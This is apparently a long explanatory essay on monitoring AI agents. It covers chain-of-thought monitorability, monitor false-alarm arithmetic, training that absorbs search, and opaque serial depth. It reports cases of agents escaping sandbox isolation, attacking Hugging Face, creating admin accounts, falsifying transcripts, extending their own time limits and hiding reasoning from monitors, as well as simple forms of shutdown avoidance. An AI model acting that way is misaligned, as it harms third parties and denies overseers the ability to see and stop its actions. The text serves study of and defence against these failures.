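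OpenAI examined two large training runs and found that reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce monitorability in either, but it warned that much larger runs might. Training a model against a monitor can make its reasoning less informative, because the model is then rewarded for text that passes the monitor, whether or not that text shows what the model is doing. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning hidden from graders.

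### Whether models can control their reasoning text

Monitoring also becomes less trustworthy if a model can choose what its reasoning shows. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) measures this ability in 13 reasoning models. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to write it only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. Controllability is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

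Current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome", according to the conference abstract of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

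Larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during training. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues) suggests that reinforcement learning might also explain why more recent Claude models had less control than earlier ones.

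The study measures whether models can follow a user's instruction about how to write their reasoning, not whether they would hide a plan of their own. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't remove every sign of a plan either, so the low scores were reassuring. OpenAI said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

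In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write incriminating information there.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. The UK AISI's own tests also showed more control in Astra (93%) than in Sol (48%). Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the earlier study found that control decreased in other models, so that reassuring trend does not hold for all models.

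The decline in monitorability came mostly from Astra writing less. It produced shorter chains of thought, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap disappeared for the longer ones. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in a test on health questions. In the health test, the researchers' change to the prompt influenced Astra's answer, but Astra gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more often wrote that it was getting round a constraint.

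Astra can also do more than Sol without writing anything. The UK AISI found that Astra, without written reasoning, had a 50% success rate on maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and minutes of competition maths don't convert directly into minutes of planning. But deciding to change a switch-off date takes a person much less than half an hour, so this result weakens the argument that such a plan must appear in the text.

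Longer reasoning was still detectable when OpenAI gave Astra secret maths problems to solve during ordinary programming work. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions detected the extra work every time. In other tests, where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require written reasoning, which includes simple forms of shutdown avoidance.

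OpenAI doesn't know the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text during training, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture don't explain the difference in control. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to serve the purpose developers now use it for. One decline between two models isn't enough evidence to predict when monitoring will stop working, but it does show that the 2025 results can't be assumed to be permanent.

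OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, and the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would produce these counts by catching 80% of Sol's cases and 37% of Astra's. But the monitor also saw the models' actions, where misbehaviour this serious is usually visible, so Astra probably did behave better, though the true difference may be smaller than the difference in flags.

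### Nine real cases among a thousand false alarms

Even an accurate monitor has trouble with rare behaviour. Suppose an agent completes a million runs and avoids shutdown in ten of them. The monitor flags 90% of real cases and 0.1% of clean runs. The share of flags that are real is then

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{10 \times 0.9 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx \frac{9}{1{,}009} \approx 0.9\%$$

The monitor flags nine of the ten real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Its g-mean² is 0.90, so a monitor can score very well on that measure even when about 99% of its flags are false.

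These false-alarm rates are realistic. The 34 flags in OpenAI's replay come to 0.063% of tasks, or about 630 in a million, although some and perhaps most of them were justified. In one flagged task, Astra changed a deployment script to get past a safeguard, which is much like editing a shutdown script. OpenAI's highest severity level is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI says only false positives and synthetic tests have ever triggered it.

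If a second monitor rereads only the flagged runs, again with 90% recall but with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the number still flagged becomes manageable.

| Stage | Real cases left | Clean runs left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the first monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

At ten minutes per flag, people would need about 168 hours to read everything the first monitor flagged, but only three hours to read what remains after the second. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same innocent edits, the second will remove fewer false alarms.

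A second review could question the agent. In a 2025 study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" with the original reasoning still in context, then monitored the new chain of thought. This generally improved detection, especially when the original reasoning was brief. The new reasoning was more informative than the answers, so the monitor needs access to both. The follow-up requires no extra compute on runs that nobody has flagged, but OpenAI tried only a few wordings and called the results preliminary.

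How much false alarms matter also depends on what an alarm triggers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can still be useful where the system can easily generate another response. A best-of-n program, for example, can drop a suspicious plan and use the next best one. A thousand unnecessary substitutions in a million runs would hardly be noticeable, but a security team called a thousand times at night for false alarms would soon stop answering.

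When the scorer favours shutdown avoidance, dropping flagged plans gives less protection as the search widens. If 1% of plans avoid shutdown and the monitor catches 90% of those, one plan in a thousand avoids shutdown and gets past the monitor. A pool of 100 plans contains at least one of these 9.5% of the time, and the scorer then picks it. Without the monitor, the figure for 100 plans would be 63%. With the monitor, it reaches 63% again once the pool grows to 1,000 plans.

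The operator can solve much of this problem by treating flagged plans as a warning even when they weren't selected. In a pool of 1,000, about ten plans avoid shutdown, and the chance that the monitor misses all of them is roughly one in 8,000. The program could pause the job whenever several plans in a pool touch the shutdown controls. A single flag would be too sensitive a trigger, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per plan, 63% of pools that size with no shutdown-avoiding plans would still produce at least one false alarm.

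Reading every candidate also multiplies the work. If the million runs each drew 100 plans, the monitor would raise about 100,000 false alarms. An operator could instead have the monitor check every selected plan and a random sample of the rejected ones, which is enough to estimate the base rate.

### Checking actions and acting in time

For shutdown avoidance in particular, checking the agent's actions makes up for much of what its text leaves out, because the tool call shows a change to a known shutdown file, whatever the agent wrote beforehand. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that monitors can flag many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught every successful attack.

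An agent's actions often don't show why it took them. An agent that deletes a scheduled job may have been clearing memory or keeping its machine on, and each needs a different fix. What the agent wrote can show which it was, but it can also mislead. The UK AISI ran Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests and examined a set of runs likely to go beyond the permitted targets. In all of them, Astra considered what was in scope, and it still often went ahead. A monitor that treated any mention of the rules as a sign of compliance would have missed those runs, and one that flagged every mention would also flag careful agents.

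If reading the text catches 70% of cases and checking the actions catches 90%, using both would catch 97%, provided their misses were independent. But the hardest cases for one method are likely to be hard for the other. For example, an agent that keeps a machine busy so that a scheduler postpones its shutdown hasn't touched any shutdown file, and its written reasoning might mention only the work.

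A monitor can correctly flag shutdown avoidance but do so too late for the operator to prevent it. OpenAI's monitoring for Astra's outside users runs alongside the agent and doesn't delay each action. It can pause or end a conversation when it finds something serious, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur first. How much this matters depends on how soon the shutdown is due. If an agent changes a 6 p.m. switch-off at 2 p.m., the operator has four hours to change it back. In Palisade's test, the agent's next request would have triggered the shutdown, so a monitor that took even a minute could have been too late.

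The scaffold can make the agent wait only before calls that write to the lifecycle settings. Most tool calls in a data-analysis job read files or run calculations, and these can go ahead without review. Writes to the lifecycle settings are rare enough that holding each one for a minute, or until a person approves it, would delay the job very little. This also reduces false alarms, because the monitor has to check a few hundred relevant calls instead of a million whole runs.

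### What people outside the laboratory can read

When an outside operator gets only a summary of the reasoning, as with Codex, the summary can omit the one sentence about the switch-off date while accurately describing everything else. The summary can also be missing altogether, as up to 80% were on long simulated cyber tasks in the UK AISI's tests of Astra. If this also happens in ordinary use, a monitor that depends on summaries will have nothing to read for most of the run.

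Hidden reasoning also limits independent checks on the developer's claims. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 recognised a test instead.

Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show all the reasoning to users, who could then report problems. They decided not to take a position, because public embarrassment might push developers to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it less useful to everyone.

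Search in the operator's own scaffold avoids part of this difficulty. When a program prompts a model for twenty written plans, the plans are ordinary output, so the operator can keep all of them whatever the provider does with the chain of thought. Models learn in training to make their output look acceptable, so the reasons stated in a plan may be more flattering than those in the hidden reasoning. But the operator can have a separate call carry out the chosen plan and block any step that isn't in it, so a change to the switch-off date would have to appear in the plan before it could happen.

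## Whether the search stays outside the weights and within its limits

While a program around the model does the searching, an operator is well protected if they keep every plan and block any step that isn't in the chosen one. Training can remove this protection by teaching the model to produce directly what the search used to find, which leaves no rejected plans to read. An agent can also get past the limits on its time, tools or contact with other agents.

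### How training absorbs a search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, improves by learning from its own search. Its neural network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. A tree search then explores possible continuations, using 800 simulations per move during training, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training adjusts the weights to bring that guess closer to the search result, so the next search starts from a better guess and can find an even better move.

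The network can absorb a lot this way. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Even without search, it was rated close to the program that beat the European Go champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. But the gap of more than 2,000 points means that AlphaGo Zero with search would win practically every game against its own network alone, so much of the search's value had stayed outside the weights.

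Developers can train language models in a similar way, by sampling many answers, keeping the highest-scoring ones and training the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning on reasoning has much the same effect without a separate selection step, because it makes high-reward texts more likely and others less likely.

Suppose 0.1% of a model's plans for the data-analysis job postpone the switch-off date, and the scorer counts only finished analyses, so it always ranks those plans first. The developer runs best-of-n on many copies of the job and trains the model until it produces plans in the same proportions as the winners. The developer then repeats this with the new model.

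| Stage | First guesses that postpone the date, with best-of-20 | With best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| After one round | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| After two rounds | 33% | over 99.9% |

After $k$ rounds the rate is

$$p_k = 1-(1-p_0)^{n^k}$$

Two rounds of 20 samples each are therefore as powerful as one search over 400. The $n$-fold limit on best-of-$n$ still holds within each round, but the second round starts from a higher base rate.

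Real training is less tidy. If each round moved the model only halfway towards the winners, the rate with best-of-20 would be about 10% after two rounds, which is still a hundred times the original. Reinforcement learning gives a comparable result. A common version rewards a high score but penalises drift from the starting model, and in the ideal case it multiplies the odds of one plan over another by

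$$e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If plans that postpone the date score 12, all others score 8 and $\beta$ is 1, the odds go up by a factor of 55. The rate rises from 0.1% to 5.2%, and to 75% if the developer repeats the training from the new model.

It helps to have a reviewer remove tampering plans before training, but less than it first appears. If the reviewer catches 90% of them, the rate of tampering plans after one round of best-of-20 is 0.2% instead of 2.0%. But the model has then learned to write more plans like the ones the reviewer couldn't recognise. If the reviewer misses all of these in the second round, the rate reaches 3.9%, compared with 0.4% if the reviewer still catches 90%.

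The example assumes that the training tasks include a shutdown the agent can interfere with, which may be unusual. A model could also learn to work around other obstacles, such as failing tests or missing permissions, and then do the same with a shutdown, even if it had never met one before. Palisade favours this kind of explanation for its results.

Once the weights contain the plan, capping the number of samples gives little protection. The plan can still appear in the trace, but without the alternatives that would show why it was chosen. If the model has learned only a habit of changing dates in configuration files, the habit would matter mainly in tasks that resemble the training tasks. But a model that has learned to compare the consequences of its options internally could find an equivalent plan in unfamiliar tasks.

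### Look-ahead inside game-playing networks

The best evidence that a network can learn this comes from games. Leela Chess Zero is a strong open-source chess engine that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its network is a transformer, like a language model's, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of words. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network with its external search turned off, on puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead.

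"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports that the chess network Leela's choice of move depended unusually heavily on its internal activity at the squares where later moves would land. Some of the network's components carried information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a simple probe (a small model trained on the network's internal activity) predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

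Leela can look more than two turns ahead in some positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead and seems to consider several lines of play. Both results vary a lot with the position.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make a level unsolvable, is a second case. In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play it with ordinary reinforcement learning and no search program. Taufeeque and colleagues later showed that the network solves more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. In 2025, Bush and colleagues read planned box routes from the network's internal state and changed its behaviour by editing those routes. A network can therefore learn to plan without external search during training.

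These examples show that a network can learn to search internally, but only in small worlds with fixed rules and after an enormous amount of practice. The Sokoban network also runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps a hidden state between runs, which an ordinary transformer doesn't do. Finding a good move internally also doesn't guarantee that the network will play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead analyses on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets" and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. By analogy, a language model might represent internally that postponing a shutdown would help and still not do it, because training had given it a strong preference for following the rules.

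### Searching without writing

Older language models were poor at even a tiny internal search. In a quick experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had to choose from a list of candidates, each made up of a few digits and a number indicating which digit counted. The right answer was the candidate whose indicated digit was largest, so the models had to score every option and pick the best. Both did far better when they could write out their working.

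Neither model could do the task when it had to answer with a single letter and the instructions came after the list. GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, probably because it could score each candidate while reading it. The prompts were simple and untuned, so the experiment is better evidence of which kind of search is harder than of what the models could do at their best.

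Part of the difficulty comes from the transformer's design. At any one position in the text, information moves up through the layers and can't go back down, so the network can't run the same scoring circuit on one candidate after another. It would need about twenty copies of the circuit in its weights to compare twenty plans at a single position, but only two to compare keeping a deadline with postponing it.

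Newer models can do much more without writing out their reasoning, as Astra's results on the UK AISI's maths problems showed. These results make it unsafe to assume that newer models still fail where GPT-4-turbo did, although the tests didn't measure internal search directly.

### Measuring how deep unwritten reasoning can go

Fabien Roger's argument about single forward passes relied on counting layers. Layers are an awkward unit because designers disagree about what counts as one, and some layers perform more sequential steps than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) counts simple operations instead.

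Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that have to happen one after another between two points people can read. It is counted on a circuit that represents the whole computation, in which each operation combines at most two numbers. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are the words it reads and writes. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then combine the results. Adding $n$ numbers has a depth of about $\log_2 n$. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of $2+4+3=9$.

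The method gives a depth of at most 4,490 for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The limit is only about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite a result from complexity theory that, if widely held conjectures are true, no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of planning in the kind of simplified world that Turner and colleagues studied. That suggests a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass, although it doesn't rule out a two-step plan.

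Changing the architecture can greatly raise the limit. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of values in each hidden vector, $T$ is the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | How opaque depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written words | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Network with recurrent blocks | A hidden state passed along the text | $(L+T)\log D$ |
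| Hidden chain of thought | Hidden vectors in place of words | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Stored vectors that the model can rewrite | No limit from $L$, $T$ or $D$ |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tighten the definition of a readable point. The model must have learned its outputs there by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code. Its developers must not have added new symbols without human meanings, or trained it to use words as a code for hidden vectors. For an ordinary transformer, they estimate the depth as

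$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

where $d$ is the width of the network and $S$ is the length of the text. A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of $80\times(52+17+17)=6{,}880$. Doubling the width adds less than 5%. If the same model reasoned for 1,000 steps in hidden vectors, its depth would be nearly 6.9 million.

Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among the models they examined that have public weights and reason in text, and depth in such models has grown slowly in recent years. They would be surprised if any private model had more than twice that depth. They find the recent Kimi K3 somewhat concerning because it uses components that add more depth per layer.

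Researchers have already built designs that reason in hidden vectors. Meta's COCONUT, from 2024, feeds the network's final hidden state back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would feed in a word. The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, can carry a hidden state through its entire text. A model can therefore write words and still have a very long, unreadable path of computation alongside them.

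Other designs are harder to classify. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole passage roughly and revises it in steps, instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it is 28.6 times as deep as the matching Gemma model if people can't read what passes between the steps, and 1.1 times as deep if they can. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a judgement about readability, which the circuit calculation can't settle.

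Less is known about the leading private models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The press has reported that Astra may reuse its layers in a loop. Sheffield and colleagues reply to Pachocki that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They think greater depth plausibly contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, but say the cause is unclear. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing Astra's depth as a multiple of a public model's, the form of reporting they recommend.

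Depth limits how much new reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but it doesn't limit what training has stored. In 2024, Deng and colleagues trained models to do in one forward pass several steps that they had previously written out. The network didn't get deeper, so Sheffield and colleagues don't count this as an increase in depth. Low depth would also do little to stop a model from using the plan in the two-round example, because training has already stored it.

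### Limits that an agent can reach

If the search stays in a program, the operator can set limits on it, and how well they hold depends largely on where the operator puts them. When the loop runs on a separate machine, nothing the agent writes can change the number of samples or prevent the program from ending. But the agent could change a time limit stored in a file it can edit.

In 2024, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, ran its AI Scientist, a system that uses a language model to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. When experiments took longer than Sakana allowed, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes kept growing until someone stepped in.

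Extending a time limit delays a stop, so it counts as shutdown avoidance in the broad sense, but it requires little motive. Raising the timeout is one of the most common repairs when a program fails with a timeout error, and the model had surely seen it many times. Sakana's remedy was equally ordinary: run such code in a sandbox with firm limits on time and storage. A timer outside the sandbox ends the experiment regardless of the code inside.

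An agent may also get around a limit it can't edit by using something inside the barrier that connects to the outside, such as a shared folder, a software store or an account with wide permissions. An operator who lists only the agent's tools may overlook these connections because they look like part of the surroundings.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they find and use security weaknesses. It started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet. But the agents shared one internal service that supplied software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

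Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

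Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be beaten in the way the instructions require. The agents soon found another way to produce passing answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for a way around the check they expected, and broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

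Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw the same pattern on a far smaller scale when they blocked the official route. The board also combined many separate searches into one, because each agent had its own budget but could leave its results for others when that budget ran out. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, the second agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

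A budget for each agent therefore did not cap the search as a whole. Suppose each agent makes ten attempts, with a 0.01% chance of coming up with an idea on each one. A single agent has about a 0.1% chance of finding the idea, but there is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will. The odds would be the same if the agents were isolated, but only those that found the idea could use it. A message board lets the others use it too. After one agent confirmed a way of extracting data from Hugging Face, participation among the agents active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%.

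The agents' recorded motives concerned the scorer and helping one another, and neither amounts to shutdown avoidance. Some agents even gave up their own runs to test something for the group. One that had plenty of budget left questioned whether ending early was worthwhile, but agreed after others urged it to. This counts against the view that every capable agent will protect its own continued operation. It is less reassuring about whether agents would avoid shutdown to finish their task, because the group's project could continue after any single agent stopped.

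### How late people read the record

The agents were fairly open about their excitement. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI had the reasoning text, the messages and several alerts, but took weeks to work out what they meant together. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training runs begin leaving notes for one another |
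| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the notes, and sees forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the shared service offline and restricts how agents can use it |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents find a new way to pass notes |
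| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives a new alert about its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the alert in June. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. In early July, the people in charge of incident response hadn't understood that agents were communicating with one another, although another team had seen this in May. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

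The plan was therefore written and kept, but nobody with the authority to stop it recognised it in time. A better chain-of-thought monitor would have helped only if it had been running. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had switched many of them off for these tests to measure what the models could do.

The agents were no substitute for a monitor. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person and none in which an agent tried to.

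Reading such a record afterwards is also a large job. The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the board and 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They spent roughly $400,000 on model time and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the record. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Operators therefore need to store the record, like the limits, where agents can't change it.

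The messages were terse and full of abbreviations, but they were in words. If agents exchanged hidden vectors instead, opaque depth would grow with the longest chain of messages, and investigators would have nothing comparable to read.

### What stopping an external search takes

Ending the main loop stops a simple scaffold, but it may not be enough if the agent can start programs, schedule jobs or leave notes. Suppose the agent with twelve analyses has scheduled a script to run at 6 p.m. and written in its memory file that the remaining work should continue on another machine. If an operator ends the loop at 5 p.m., the script will still run at 6, and the next agent to read the file may take the note as an instruction. Even a well-designed service can have this problem, since the log that lets Anthropic's hosted agents resume after a crash could also let them resume after a deliberate stop.

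A full stop needs several steps, in roughly this order:

```
block new runs from starting
end every running loop, including any that agents started
cancel scheduled jobs and background scripts
revoke the keys and accounts that agents held or created
copy the shared notes and files for investigators, then clear them
watch for further activity, and repeat if there is any
```

The operator blocks new runs first because a scheduler could otherwise replace each loop the operator ends. Copying the notes before clearing them preserves evidence of what the agents had planned.

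OpenAI had to do nearly all of this. In the first hours of July 20, its staff shut down six workloads and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment off from the shared service. By July 23, they believed they had shut down every workload that used models from the research model's family, but on July 29 they found one more version still running.

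Leftover material was dangerous because later agents could use it without repeating the work that produced it. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found items that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents had taken no part in the original work.

Clearing the notes may also fail if the model has learned to make new ones. When OpenAI replaced the shared service on July 6, it erased the old messages, but agents had a new message board two days later. OpenAI says it had trained the research model while agents could use the earlier board. Training may have taught the model this practice, as it taught the postponed deadline in the two-round example. The agents may also have come up with the idea again. The agent that started the main board had no information about an earlier one, and it inferred step by step in its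 reasoning that others might read what it wrote.

If the habit is in the weights, stopping it requires withdrawing or retraining the model. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and using the research model and models derived from it, and moved the stored weights to restricted storage. A company that rents a model from a provider can end its own loops and delete its own notes, but only the provider can withdraw or retrain the weights.
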